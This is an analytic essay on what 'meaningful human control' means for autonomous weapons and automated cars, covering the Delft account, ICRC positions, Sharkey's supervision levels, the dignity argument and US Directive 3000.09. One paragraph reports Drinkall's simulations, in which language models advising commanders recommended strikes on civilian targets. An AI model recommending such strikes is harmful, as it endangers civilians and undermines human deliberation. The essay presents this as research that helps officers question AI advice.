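The second condition adapts Fischer and Ravizza's requirement of ownership. Drunk drivers may be unable to control their cars when they crash, but they are still responsible because the crash traces back to an earlier, sober decision to drink before driving. With an autonomous system, responsibility can trace back to other people. A pilot who relies on a collision-avoidance system should check beforehand that it will let a pilot do what the job requires. If the pilot checked properly and the system still failed, responsibility may pass to an engineer or an inspector.

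Under the *tracing condition*, at least one person involved in designing or using the system must be in a position to understand its capabilities and possible effects, and to understand that others may legitimately hold that person to account for those effects. The same person must meet both requirements. The condition is meant to ensure that somebody is able and motivated to prevent harm, not only that someone can be blamed afterwards.

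A weapon can meet the tracking condition without meeting the tracing condition. Suppose an army uses a weapon only in a stretch of desert, where it reliably distinguishes tanks from other vehicles and holds fire when a civilian car approaches. The programmers know that it would do badly in a town, but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility, but because of poor training they think the weapon would do just as well in a town. The weapon tracks the relevant reasons in the desert, but tracing fails because nobody both knows the weapon's limits and accepts responsibility for its use. The split between programmers and commanders is Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example, to which the desert has been added here, and they call the result a responsibility gap. People may not notice the gap until someone moves the weapon to a town.

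Suppose a commander knows that a weapon cannot tell an ambulance from an army lorry, and knows who will be blamed if it hits an ambulance. The commander launches it anyway, hoping that no ambulance will come by. Tracing holds because the commander understands both the weapon and the responsibility, but tracking fails because an ambulance on the road would be a strong reason to hold fire and the weapon would not respond to it.

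### A hand on the trigger

Article 36's button-presser can fire the weapon but has no information. On the Delft account, a person in that position may also lack meaningful control because they can influence only an unimportant part of the process, or because they misjudge what the machine can do. Devitt compares an expert archer, who judges the wind and waits for a lull, with a novice who shoots rashly. Both release the arrow themselves, but the novice cannot guide it to the target.

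Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a person can have control in the morally relevant sense while distant from the attack in space and time. They are replying to some critics of autonomous weapons, including the philosopher Peter Asaro, who want a human operator to decide on each attack shortly before it happens. They partly agree with Mark Roorda, who argued that NATO's targeting procedures could keep a weapon under sufficient control even if no operator takes part in the engagement. But they object that a commander can follow these procedures without understanding how the weapon behaves, how easily an enemy could tamper with it, or whether staff could switch it off in time.

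Devitt also imagines an arrow with stabilisers that steer it back to the path the archer chose, and concludes that no human controls this arrow, although it abides by human intent. The tracking condition suggests the opposite, which is more plausible. With the stabilisers, where the arrow lands depends more on the archer's aim and less on the wind, so the archer gains control by leaving part of the steering to them. Devitt then asks whether a missile that aborts by itself when a child walks into the target building would still be under meaningful human control, and leaves the question open. On the Delft account, it is under more control than an ordinary missile if the people who launched it would want it to abort and somebody understands and answers for the abort function.

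In 2018, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven thought that existing weapons failed the tracking condition in unstructured surroundings, because the weapons could not adjust to everything that matters morally on a battlefield. That judgement depends partly on what software could do then, but their doubts about whether commanders understand their weapons do not, and more complicated software may well strengthen those doubts.

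### Four properties for designers

An engineer cannot build "responsiveness to moral reasons" directly. *Meaningful human control*, by Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, derives four properties that designers can work on and illustrates them with two systems. One is a car that can complete a whole journey by itself, although its driver must stay alert and take over when asked. The other scores job applicants' video interviews from their faces, words and tone of voice, and advances those who reach a score set by the employer.

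Makers of automated cars already specify an "operational design domain", meaning the roads, weather and traffic in which the car can work. The group adds an explicit moral domain, meaning where and how the car ought to work. Everyone knows that a hammer shouldn't be used as a weapon, but somebody has to write down such limits for a complex system. For the car, this means listing the values at stake, such as safety, shorter journeys and independence for older people, and then building in constraints. Geofencing, for instance, keeps a car inside a permitted area.

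People and software need *compatible representations* of the task, of each other's limits and of who is doing what. If the driver thinks the car is steering while the software leaves the steering to the driver, nobody is steering. In the hiring case, the employer, the applicant and the software may each use a different definition of "teamwork".

*Ability and authority that match responsibility.* Here the group adopts an ordering from earlier research on human–machine systems:

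ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

Nobody should have authority over a task they cannot perform, or responsibility for one they have no authority over. A driver whose car alerts them at the last second has the authority to brake and will get the blame for not braking, but has no time to do it. A manager who signs off hiring scores without looking at the candidates has only formal final authority.

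*Links between the machine's actions and responsible people.* The forward link is that people who make a morally important decision know, when they make it, that they are responsible for what the machine then does. For example, if the car recognises an accident and pulls over, it should remind the driver of the duty to help the victims. The backward link is that investigators can readily trace an outcome to the human decisions behind it, which requires designers and users to log those decisions. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues admit that this may require more than the original tracing condition did.

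Only the first of these is mainly about the machine and its limits. The other three depend on what people know, what they can do and what they accept responsibility for. So designers who set out to specify the control also specify a good deal about the human, but they do not specify which human. The person who understands the system may be an engineer who left the project years ago, and the theory does not require the operator to deliberate well when using it.

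### A system with no weapon

The self-driving car shows how the standard changes with the setting. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think such a car should always comply with traffic rules set by a public authority, and sometimes with unwritten conventions between road users, but need not follow a driver's private interpretation of the rules. A car that refuses to jump a red light for a driver who is late for work is therefore still under meaningful human control, although not under that driver's control at that moment. The car also need not be able to apply the law of armed conflict, because that law is not relevant on a motorway.

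They add that changing the surroundings can improve tracking as much as changing the machine can. If a car cannot deal safely with cyclists and pedestrians, planners could give automated cars separate lanes, so the car never has to respond to reasons it would miss.

A rule that the driver must supervise is not enough to satisfy the tracing condition. Designers also need evidence about whether real drivers are able and willing to take over when the car signals them to. If they aren't, drivers may need new training and licences.

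### Control over the weapon's effects

The ICRC holds a version of this view that does not draw on the philosophy of free will. Its position on autonomous weapons (ICRC, 2021) treated the difficulty of anticipating and limiting these weapons' effects as a "loss of human control and judgement". According to Varella's (2025) summary, *Report on the virtual informal consultation of the GGE on LAWS*, the ICRC was more explicit at an online meeting of the GGE on 28 May 2025. It said that people do not need direct physical control of the weapon at all times, but do need to keep control over its effects. The British and Mexican delegations also spoke of controlling effects.

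According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the person who activates an autonomous weapon must assess, at activation, every strike it might make over the whole area and period in which it is active, because that person does not choose the particular strikes. The assessment must also allow for reasonably foreseeable changes. The ICRC counts each engagement of a specific person or object as an attack that begins at activation. This partly addresses Moyes's fear that armies would stretch one "attack" to cover an entire operation.

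Nobody could make such an assessment for a weapon that roams a city for a week. The ICRC concludes that the assessment is possible only under strict limits on the types of target, the duration, area and scale of use, and the situations in which armies use the weapon. It would allow autonomous weapons only where there are no civilians or civilian objects, and only against objects such as tanks, radars and warships, which are military by nature and so are likely to have the same legal status when the weapon strikes.

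A rough calculation with invented numbers shows why these limits count as control. Suppose that civilian vehicles which the sensors would mistake for a target turn up at a steady rate of 0.02 per square kilometre per hour. A weapon that searches 5 square kilometres for one hour will meet 0.1 of them on average (0.02 × 5 × 1), or about one every ten missions. If the same weapon searches 50 square kilometres for ten hours, it will meet an average of ten on a single mission. The software is identical, but the second commander has much less control over whom the weapon hits.

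Limits on a weapon's use do not help if the user cannot tell what it will do within them. The ICRC would prohibit weapons whose output the user cannot understand, predict or explain, and compares firing them to "blind firing". It has similar doubts about weapons that keep learning after activation, and about swarms whose collective behaviour people can predict only in terms of probability.

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) contains the clearest statement on the word "meaningful". It describes requirements to test these weapons, and to make their targeting functions adequately predictable and reliable, as "essential to ensuring that human control is meaningful". So at least part of what makes the control meaningful is a property of the machine. The ICRC combines this reading with demands on the human. It insists that a person must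 judge the lawfulness of each attack in its context and cannot delegate that judgement to a machine, and it wants human supervisors who can step in. A person also has to do the "anticipating" of effects.

At the May 2025 meeting, Human Rights Watch objected that limits people set long before an attack are not enough. This dispute over timing divides people who might otherwise agree that control means control over effects.

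The ICRC and the Delft philosophers would agree about separate lanes for cars and empty seas for weapons, but they differ over a deliberate crime. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it for an unlawful attack to gain a military advantage. They conclude that the weapon is under meaningful human control, because its behaviour reflects the commander's wishes and (bad) reasons, and the commander is plainly to blame. The attack would fail the ICRC's test, which is whether users can limit the effects "as required by IHL".

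### Whose reasons count?

The deliberate crime exposes a difficulty in the tracking condition. Suppose a commander orders a weapon to destroy a bridge, and it holds fire because its designers programmed it never to strike within 200 metres of a hospital. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow that a system may be under meaningful human control without always tracking its operator's reasons, if it sufficiently tracks the relevant reasons of others in the chain, such as designers or legislators. This weapon can therefore meet the condition. But the weapon in the unlawful attack also meets it, by tracking its commander's reasons and ignoring the legislators'. When there is so much freedom to choose whose reasons count, almost any working machine tracks someone's reasons.

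They reply that "relevant" is a moral term, and that the theory leaves the question of which reasons are relevant to ethics and law. Two people can accept the tracking condition and still disagree about whether a given weapon meets it. They add that meaningful human control is necessary, but not sufficient, for a system to be morally acceptable. This position is consistent if the purpose is to ensure that somebody is responsible, but it will disappoint anyone who hoped that the phrase would protect civilians.

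Critics have pointed out a further ambiguity in "reasons". A motivating reason is whatever moves someone to act, such as a commander's belief that a building is a barracks. A normative reason is a fact that counts for or against the act, such as the fact that the building is now a school. If a weapon detects that the building is a school and holds fire, its behaviour fits the normative reason but not the commander's motivating one. Guidance control seems to require the normative kind. Addicts always act on motivating reasons, but the theory says they lack control because they cannot act on the good reasons they have to stop.

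That answer causes a problem under some moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, on which normative reasons are the same for everyone. If a fact is a reason for the designer, it is equally a reason for the commander and the voter, so tracking such reasons cannot show which of these people is in control. The simplest repair is to use tracing alone to decide who is responsible, and tracking only to decide whether the system responds to what matters. The verdict on the unlawful attack would also need a new defence, because the weapon does not respond to any of the reasons against the attack. The best defence is probably that the commander is part of the system and could have responded to those reasons by not launching.

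Another line of criticism examines the phrase word by word. "Human" might refer to the designer, who would control the training data, the operator, who would control a particular output, the government, which would control the settings in which people may use the system, or the person on the receiving end, who would control how the system represents them. "Meaningful" might refer to the decisions that matter most in people's lives, which people should keep for themselves. In the hiring example, the system may respond very well to the employer who sets the pass mark, while the applicants never see their scores and cannot correct them. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues would include the applicants' interests when defining the moral domain, but taking the applicants' reasons into account is less than giving them control.

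Liu and Xu argue that society should settle such conflicts by agreeing on the ethical priorities of self-driving cars, such as whether to favour passengers or pedestrians in a crash, instead of leaving them to programmers alone. They also note that preferences differ between cultures, so people may not agree. Weapons at least have a fallback, because IHL binds the parties to an armed conflict whatever their commanders, designers or voters would prefer. This is a good reason to favour the ICRC's version for weapons, although that version leaves out any moral reasons that the law does not recognise.

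### Measuring tracking

Tracking depends on what a system would do in situations that may never arise, and testers can stage only some of them. They can test fairly directly whether the system tracks facts, for example by showing the classifier huskies in snow and wolves on grass. But if a system makes no errors in *N* independent tests, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*N* (at 95 per cent confidence). To support a claim of fewer than one error in 1,000, testers therefore need about 3,000 tests without an error. Even then, the result applies only to conditions like those of the tests, and in war an enemy will be trying to create different ones.

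Reasons are harder to test than facts. Testers can label a photograph "husky" and mark the answer right or wrong, but they can't label civilian harm "excessive" in the same way because no fixed ratio defines it. A test could show that a weapon responds consistently to higher expected casualties, but not that it stops at the right point. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues accept that checking whether a system stays within its moral domain requires deliberation in context and has no yes-or-no answer. They mention work that tries to quantify parts of the theory, including a person's causal responsibility, but think that its simplifying assumptions need attention before it can describe realistic settings.

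### A threshold or a direction?

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that people may need to set a "reasonable threshold" for how reliably a system must respond to the world, and that the threshold will vary with the system's purpose. A care robot should respond more readily to signs of distress than a robot in a shop. They do not say how to find the threshold. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose four properties, each of which comes in degrees, and improving any of them brings more meaningful human control. A system that lacks one of them is not under meaningful human control, but having all four to some extent does not guarantee that it is. They are more explicit that how much is sufficient in any given context is still an open question. Liu and Xu similarly describe MHC as more of a control philosophy than a specific theory that people can act on.

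The account therefore shows designers how to increase meaningful human control and rules out the worst cases, though it cannot rank every pair of designs. If one car does at least as well as another on all four properties and better on one, it is under more meaningful human control. But one car may respond better to cyclists, while the makers of another keep much better records of who decided what. The theory does not specify how much of one property makes up for a lack of another, so a regulator who could license only one of the two cars would have to choose on other grounds.

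The ICRC comes closer to a threshold, because it would ban weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, although "sufficiently" is again a matter of degree. But for every other autonomous weapon, it wants limits that a commander can at least check before switching the weapon on, such as a maximum area, a maximum duration and a list of permitted targets.

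## The view that "meaningful" describes the human contribution

On the human reading, "meaningful" sets a standard for what the person using a weapon knows and thinks about before an attack. A weapon can obey its operator perfectly and still kill people whom the operator would have spared after a moment's thought. In version B of the eight-second case, better engineering would not have saved the farm workers, because the operator approved the strike without thinking. The ICRC's limits on area and duration also depend on a commander who finds out what is in the area and thinks about it before launch.

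### Time to deliberate

The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) sets this standard very high, as Crootof complained. ICRAC (2018) repeated its three conditions of awareness, time to deliberate and a quick means of aborting in a statement to the GGE, and said every attack should ideally meet them. The deliberation must cover what the target is, whether attacking it is necessary and appropriate, and what incidental or accidental harm is likely.

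The reason for insisting on time comes from psychology. ICRAC's chair, Noel Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, distinguishes automatic reasoning, which people use to ride a bicycle, from the slower deliberative reasoning they need for something like a diplomatic decision. Deliberation takes attention and memory, so stress or hurry easily disrupts it. Automatic reasoning starts first, and people who rely on it to judge a target tend to make four mistakes:

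- They suppress doubt, so something that might be a lawful target becomes one that certainly is.
- They invent intentions. Someone who sees people loading rakes onto a truck may take the rakes for rifles.
- They accept suggestions, including a computer's suggestion of a target.
- They ignore missing evidence. A man firing a rifle may look hostile until somebody looks around and sees the wolf that is hunting his goats.

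Sharkey then adapts a scale from research on how people supervise machines, and judges each level by whether it leaves room for deliberation.

| Level | Arrangement | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack | Ideal |
| 2 | A program lists targets and a person chooses which to attack | Acceptable if the person really deliberates |
| 3 | A program selects a target and a person must approve it | Unacceptable |
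| 4 | A program selects a target and a person has a limited time to veto it | Unacceptable |
| 5 | A program selects and attacks a target with no human involvement | Unacceptable |

The munition in the eight-second case is at level 4. Sharkey objects that at this level the attack goes ahead unless someone intervenes, which undermines the presumptions in IHL that protect civilians. His example is the US Army's Patriot missile-defence system, which shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 during the Iraq war, killing three airmen. Requiring human approval before the attack would only move the munition to level 3. Sharkey rejects that level too, because experiments show that people there tend to approve a computer's wrong recommendations.

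Sharkey defines the levels by who does what but ranks them by how well people think, and these do not always match. An officer who studies one suggested target for an hour before approving it is at level 3, while an officer who picks ten targets from a list in a minute is at level 2. Sharkey accounts for the hasty officer by making level 2 conditional, and he warns that people may simply take the top item on a ranked list. But he makes no similar allowance for the careful officer at level 3, who ought to pass if deliberation is what matters. The best defence of his verdict is that people who see a single suggestion rarely look for evidence against it, however long they have. That is an empirical claim, and it may hold for only some interfaces.

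### A pilot with seconds to decide

In Just Security in 2015, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre of CNAS identified three fears behind the demand for meaningful human control: that nobody will be accountable, that people will pass the moral responsibility for killing to a machine, and that weapons will run out of control on the battlefield. They thought a definition should address these fears without excluding large numbers of weapons that have caused no controversy for decades. They therefore studied how armed forces already use weapons, and derived the three components that Crootof later cited: informed and conscious decisions, sufficient information, and tested weapons with trained operators. Operators must know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their actions are lawful.

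The decision and the information concern the person, while testing and training also concern the system, since a trained operator cannot control a badly designed weapon. CNAS's *Statement to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015) adds that the tests should be run in a realistic operating environment.

Horowitz and Scharre's main example is a fighter pilot who has a few seconds to decide whether to fire at an enemy aircraft beyond visual range. Everything the pilot knows about the aircraft comes from sensors and computers, and a computer guides the missile. Horowitz and Scharre say that this pilot has meaningful human control. Sharkey's conditions suggest that the pilot does not, because they require time to deliberate. A few seconds is enough to make a conscious decision, but hardly enough to compare alternatives or ask what evidence is missing.

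The pilot's case is probably less troubling than Sharkey's conditions make it look. Much of the thinking can happen before take-off, when commanders set the rules for opening fire and brief the pilot on which aircraft to expect. In making the final decision, the pilot then applies a judgement that people have already formed. This works in a fairly empty sky, but less well over a road where many kinds of lorries pass all day, because planners cannot determine in advance what each lorry is.

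CNAS took no position on whether states should adopt the concept. Its components describe how people control non-autonomous weapons, so they cannot by themselves show that the same amount of thought would be enough for autonomous ones.

### Three roles for a person

In their 2019 report for ICRAC, *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini ask what purpose the human serves. They derive a role for the human from each of the three main moral and legal objections to autonomous weapons. In later work they called these roles the fail-safe actor, the accountability attractor and the moral agency enactor.

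The *fail-safe actor* stops a malfunction from turning into an attack on civilians. Systems built with machine learning can make mistakes that a person would easily notice. Researchers have tricked such systems into identifying a turtle as a rifle. So even a weapon that makes fewer mistakes than soldiers do on average may make some that no soldier would. Suppose, for illustration, that one in every 100 targets a weapon proposes is unlawful, and that a careful reviewer catches 19 out of 20 of them. Then one proposal in 2,000 leads to an unlawful strike. If the reviewer approves everything, one in 100 does, the same as with no reviewer.

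The *accountability attractor* ensures that someone can answer for a crime. International criminal law requires a guilty state of mind, such as intent, knowledge or recklessness. If a weapon chooses the target, the commander can say its behaviour was unforeseeable, and the programmers can say they played only a small part. A person who considered and approved that particular target has no such excuse, provided they understood what they were approving. This condition is a good reason to apply the standard to the human. Someone who approved without understanding would, like Crootof's scapegoat, attract blame without deserving much of it.

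The *moral agency enactor* ensures that a moral agent, not a machine, makes decisions about people's lives, bodies and property. This role is based on the argument from dignity.

Amoroso and Tamburrini think that human control must serve all three functions, but that how much control this takes depends on the weapon and its use. They propose "if-then" rules. The "if" part covers what the mission is, where it takes place and how the weapon works. The "then" part sets a level on a slightly modified version of Sharkey's scale. Levels 1 and 2 are the default, and states may go lower only where they have agreed on an exception:

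- Level 3 may be enough if planners have already chosen the target, because the operator only has to confirm that nothing relevant has changed. It may also be enough at sea or in a desert with no civilians, where the operator can still check whether enemy soldiers have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight.
- Level 4, at which a person supervises the weapon and can override it, may be enough for systems such as the Phalanx or Israel's Iron Dome that defend occupied sites and vehicles against incoming missiles.
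- Level 5 is never enough.

A weapon that loiters, learns or operates in a swarm is harder to predict, which counts in favour of a higher level. The scheme is more practical than Sharkey's single verdict for each level because it can treat ship defences differently from weapons that search for targets over towns. But every exception needs international agreement. States could not agree on the word "negotiate" in November 2026, so they would find it hard to agree on a list of weapons.

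At every level, the operator has to be able to think usefully about the weapon's proposals. Amoroso and Tamburrini therefore require that operators be trained not to overtrust the system, and that they receive information they can understand and an explanation of why the system suggests a target. They acknowledged in 2019 that such explanations were mostly unavailable for deep neural networks, and concluded that weapons without them were incompatible with meaningful human control.

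### Mindful control and meaningful deliberation

Holland Michel finds "meaningful" too passive as well as too vague. In the norms that states are considering, he writes, control means mechanisms for intervening and an accountable chain of command. An operator can have both without any immediate obligation to use them. In an April 2026 opinion piece, he therefore proposed "mindful human control", which requires the user to be "present, conscious, and undistracted".

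This includes attention to one's own state of mind, which psychologists call metacognition. A mindful operator of a target-recognition system would notice when they were too tired to judge well, or ask whether prejudice makes some people look more like targets. Designers can encourage this with "cognitive forcing", meaning features that make users think before they decide. For example, the interface could block approval until the operator has checked other sources for civilians near the target.

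Holland Michel accepts that it may be too late to change the diplomats' vocabulary, and suggests that people could instead use mindfulness to judge whether control is meaningful. After an incident, investigators would ask whether the user was attentive, trusted the AI uncritically or dismissed it blindly. These questions are more definite than whether the control was meaningful, but they leave open how attentive the user must be. He calls the standard measurable but doesn't say how to measure it. An extra check can also become a habit, so that the operator clicks through two screens without thinking instead of one.

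He mentions Toby Drinkall of the Oxford Internet Institute as someone who wants to replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human deliberation", but *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) presents deliberation as a prerequisite for meaningful human control. The paper is about AI systems that advise commanders, not weapons that select targets themselves. Conditions such as a means of aborting an attack fit weapons better than advice. With advice, it matters whether the officer can critically assess and compare the courses of action the system suggests, with enough time and enough awareness of the system's limitations for reflective judgement "rather than passive acceptance".

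Drinkall argues that large language models make this harder because they produce fluent justifications for whatever they recommend, and because armies adopt them partly to make decisions faster. To find out what such systems might recommend, Drinkall ran 90 simulated crises with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1, which newer models have since overtaken. All three chose some civilian targets. LLaMA 3.1 averaged 3.47 strikes on them per simulation, and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90. An officer who knows this about a model has a reason to question its next suggestion, so testing models can improve the human contribution.

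However, Drinkall defines deliberation as a capacity. An officer may have the time, knowledge and ability to compare three plans, but take the one at the top of the screen without comparing them. The definition therefore seems open to Holland Michel's complaint about mechanisms, since a person can have a capacity without using it.

### The argument from dignity

In the arguments so far, deliberation is valuable because it prevents mistakes and keeps people accountable. The argument from dignity would still apply if machines made no mistakes. Drinkall separates two claims in it. The status claim is that nobody may treat a person as a mere object of calculation. The agency claim is that decisions affecting fundamental rights must come from accountable human deliberation.

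The agency claim supports the human reading most directly. The law of war often permits soldiers to attack enemy combatants without obliging them to, so after checking that a target is lawful, someone must still decide whether to kill or spare that person. Only a moral agent can recognise what is at stake in that decision, and a machine is not a moral agent. A person who approves a killing without thinking has hardly made the decision either. As Amoroso and Tamburrini put it, people facing an autonomous weapon cannot appeal to the shared humanity of those on the other side.

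The philosopher Robert Sparrow finds the absence of human intention in such attacks "profoundly disrespectful". Susanne Burri, also a philosopher, replies that an autonomous weapon is no more disrespectful than a lion hunting its prey. The comparison leaves out the people who release the weapon. If someone let a lion loose in a camp, we would ask what that person thought of the people inside.

But this also weakens Sparrow's claim, because a commander who launches an autonomous weapon does intend something towards the people in its path, even without making a decision about each of them. Artillery crews don't decide about each person when they shell a trench either, and few people conclude that every shell violates the dignity of those it hits. Defenders of the argument can answer that the crew's commander at least decided to attack the people in that trench at that time, whereas a weapon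 that searches for targets for hours may kill someone whom nobody had in mind even as a member of a group. If that is the difference, the dignity argument rules out some autonomous weapons but not others, depending on how specific the human decision was.

A more basic disagreement is about what ethics requires. In *Written Evidence (AIW0004)* to the UK Parliament, Enemark contrasts people who focus on agency, and tend to think that only humans can make moral decisions, with people who focus on outcomes, and are more open to AI if it leads to better decisions overall. Human errors in war give some support to the second group. According to CNA (2018), a US research organisation, misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties that US forces inflicted in Afghanistan, and the people misidentified included girls cutting grass with sickles. CNA would rather focus on preventing such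 errors than on human control. People in the first group can accept these figures and still object to killing by machine, but they then have to say how many additional deaths they would accept to uphold that principle. If the number is large, their argument is hard to accept, because the civilians who die also have dignity.

The argument is strongest when the target is a person, because nobody owes a radar station or an incoming missile any deliberation for its own sake. The ICRC's proposals reflect this difference. Its *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) grounds human control in ethical concerns as well as in law, and its *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a blog post of 3 December, calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. In 2018 Human Rights Watch counted 26 states in favour of a pre-emptive ban on all fully autonomous weapons. It reported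 that governments' main concerns included moral shortcomings and the Martens Clause, a provision of international humanitarian law that appeals to humanity and the public conscience.

### Deliberation without power

In version A of the eight-second case, the operator did everything Sharkey or Holland Michel could ask, and only the abort link failed. If "meaningful" described only the human contribution, this case would count as meaningful human control.

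None of the writers discussed here would accept that result. ICRAC requires a means of aborting the attack, Horowitz and Scharre require a tested weapon, and the fail-safe actor must be able to make the weapon fail safely. The standard would not become purely human if we counted authority as part of a person's contribution and said that the operator in version A had none. Whether an order has any effect depends on the machine, so this brings the control reading back in. In practice, these writers hold versions of the joint reading that focus mostly on the person.

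*Designing Lethal Decisions*, from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, goes further and locates control mainly in design. It argues that real-time human oversight cannot reliably compensate for a badly built system. It also questions whether one person in the moment reflects the right priorities better than a system that consistently applies doctrine, rules of engagement and ethical constraints. This is a fair point about priorities, which designers can debate for months, but it is less convincing about facts, because no designer knows who will be sitting in the lorry. ICRAC more plausibly divides the work between operators, who must carry out certain tasks in each attack ("control by use"), and engineers, who must make the weapon incapable of operating without meaningful human control ("control by design").

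### Checking what someone thought

Nobody can inspect an operator's attention the way engineers can test an abort link. Engelsberg Ideas' *Drone warfare with a moral code* uses this as an argument for machines. An AI system could record how much weight it gave each consideration, so others could audit and challenge its choice, whereas a human decision made in three seconds under fire leaves no such record.

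One reply is that courts already judge states of mind. They decide whether a killer acted with intent, or whether a driver was careless, from what the person did, knew and had time to do. Holland Michel's questions for investigators would work the same way. Even a complete log of the machine's weights would not show that anyone had considered the target.

Investigators can also use logs to detect some failures to deliberate. If an operator approved 600 targets in a ten-hour shift, each had one minute on average, including the time the operator spent on everything else. An investigator could conclude that nobody weighed the civilian harm properly. Longer review times are much weaker evidence of proper deliberation, because an operator who spent ten minutes on each target may not have been thinking about it. States could therefore agree on a maximum number of approvals per hour and check it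 against the records, but this limit would exclude only the worst cases. Even that would be difficult between enemies, since neither side is likely to show the other its targeting logs during a war.

### When there is no time

A missile that flies at 700 metres per second and appears on a ship's radar 14 kilometres away will arrive in 20 seconds. If five arrive together, a person who has to approve each interception has four seconds for each. A crew that followed Sharkey's conditions would still be deliberating when the missiles hit the ship.

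Part of the answer is that slowness is sometimes the aim. Holland Michel sees it as an advantage that nobody can rush a mindful act, because the standard would then limit the pace of attacks. That makes sense for an attack that can wait, but the ship's crew cannot choose the pace. For them, Amoroso and Tamburrini allow supervision with a veto, and admit that some split-second defences may be too fast for people to follow. They suggest a special regime with purpose-built displays that would use colours to show how closely an incoming object resembles a known projectile. The dignity argument does not rule this out, since the target is a missile rather than a person.

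The Patriot losses show that an exception for weapons that target only objects can also be dangerous. The system was designed to shoot down missiles, but it also shot down two aircraft with people in them. The exception is safe only if the weapon can reliably distinguish occupied objects from unoccupied ones, or if the people who deploy it keep friendly and civilian aircraft away.

Supporters of deliberation can also have it take place earlier. *Meaningful human command* proposes an "advance control directive", written before the system is deployed, as a way to establish human command over actions that happen too fast for human control. The people who write the directive can take days to decide what the weapon may fire at and under what conditions, and they can record who is responsible. This gives them enough time for the deliberation Sharkey wants, but they will know less than the crew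 about what is in the sky when the weapon is used.

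## The case for replacing the phrase

Holland Michel would replace "meaningful" in "meaningful human control" but keep "control". Other critics think "control" causes more trouble, because it makes people picture one operator with a hand on a switch. The US government prefers "judgment", and some military researchers prefer "command". The legal scholar Merel Ekelhof argues that armed forces spread control over so many people that a standard built around one operator does not accurately describe what they do.

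### Judgment instead of control

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the directive in November 2012. That was five months before Article 36 published *Killer Robots*, so the directive's drafters were not responding to the phrase "meaningful human control". Scharre (2023), who led the drafting group, later helped CNAS develop its components of meaningful human control, so the two phrases don't belong to opposing groups.

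The department kept the formula when it reissued the directive in January 2023 as *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) concluded that the new directive revised the policy without radically changing it, and called the directive an inadequate response to the risks. It also noted that the definition of an autonomous weapon now referred to an "operator" instead of a "human operator", though the formula still requires human judgment.

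American officials have given two main reasons for avoiding "control". One is that a person can have control without using any judgment. In a working paper for the GGE in August 2018, the United States described an operator who can control every aspect of a weapon but reflexively approves the strikes it recommends. This is version B of the lorry strike, and it closely resembles Article 36's button-presser. The United States used the example to argue for replacing the word "control", rather than adding an adjective to it as Article 36 did.

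The other reason is that an automated function may carry out a person's intention better than manual control does. A guided missile, for instance, is more likely than an unguided rocket to hit the target the soldier chose. Earlier editions of the *Defense Primer* accordingly explained that human judgment requires broader involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, rather than manual control of it.

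This second reason is a good argument against manual control, but few of the writers discussed so far call for manual control. On the Delft account, the guided missile gives the soldier more control, as the stabilisers did for Devitt's archer. The United States wants automation here to provide what the control reading requires, though it uses a different term for it.

### Does judgment give anyone power over the outcome?

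The word "judgment" alone does not imply that the operator's judgment decides what happens. In version A, the operator judged correctly that the lorry was carrying farm workers, and the munition hit it anyway. The preposition "over" helps slightly. People usually have judgment *about* something and control *over* it, so "judgment over the use of force" suggests that the judgment is supposed to determine the outcome.

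The rest of the directive is more helpful. It requires rigorous testing of hardware and software, and it requires a weapon to complete its engagements within the time, area and other limits that its commanders and operators intend, or to break off or ask for further input if it cannot. These requirements apply to the machine, and a reviewer who took them seriously could reject the munition in version A because its abort link is unreliable.

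Version B is a harder case. The directive requires designers to *allow* judgment, and the operator had a clear picture and eight seconds, which may or may not count as allowing an "appropriate" level. But a separate clause requires the people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons to do so "with appropriate care" and in accordance with the law. An operator who approves everything on sight presumably breaks that rule. The directive as a whole therefore comes fairly close to the joint reading, since some clauses apply to the machine and others to the person, but its best-known phrase covers only part of this.

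That matters when other people borrow the phrase. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill, as described in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it does not explain what that judgment would look like. The bill would also write some of the directive's testing rules into law, but those rules would cover fully autonomous weapons, and an officer who uses AI to plan an attack might not be using an autonomous weapon.

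The word "appropriate" also leaves a lot open. The United States defends it by arguing that no fixed level of judgment suits every weapon and setting, and ship defences and strikes on a town do need different levels. But the department that wants the weapon also decides which level is appropriate for it. A treaty with the same wording would leave that decision to each government, unless it also listed what the judgment has to cover.

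### The directive in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered an update of the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department, which it calls the Department of War, 90 days, until 3 September, to issue the update and required it to review the directive every year after that. The department does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is still the best public guide to its policy.

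The memorandum requires AI systems to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". This is close to the control reading. The memorandum contains no formula about human judgment and doesn't specify who must do the monitoring or how well they must understand what they see, although it keeps commanders accountable at every level.

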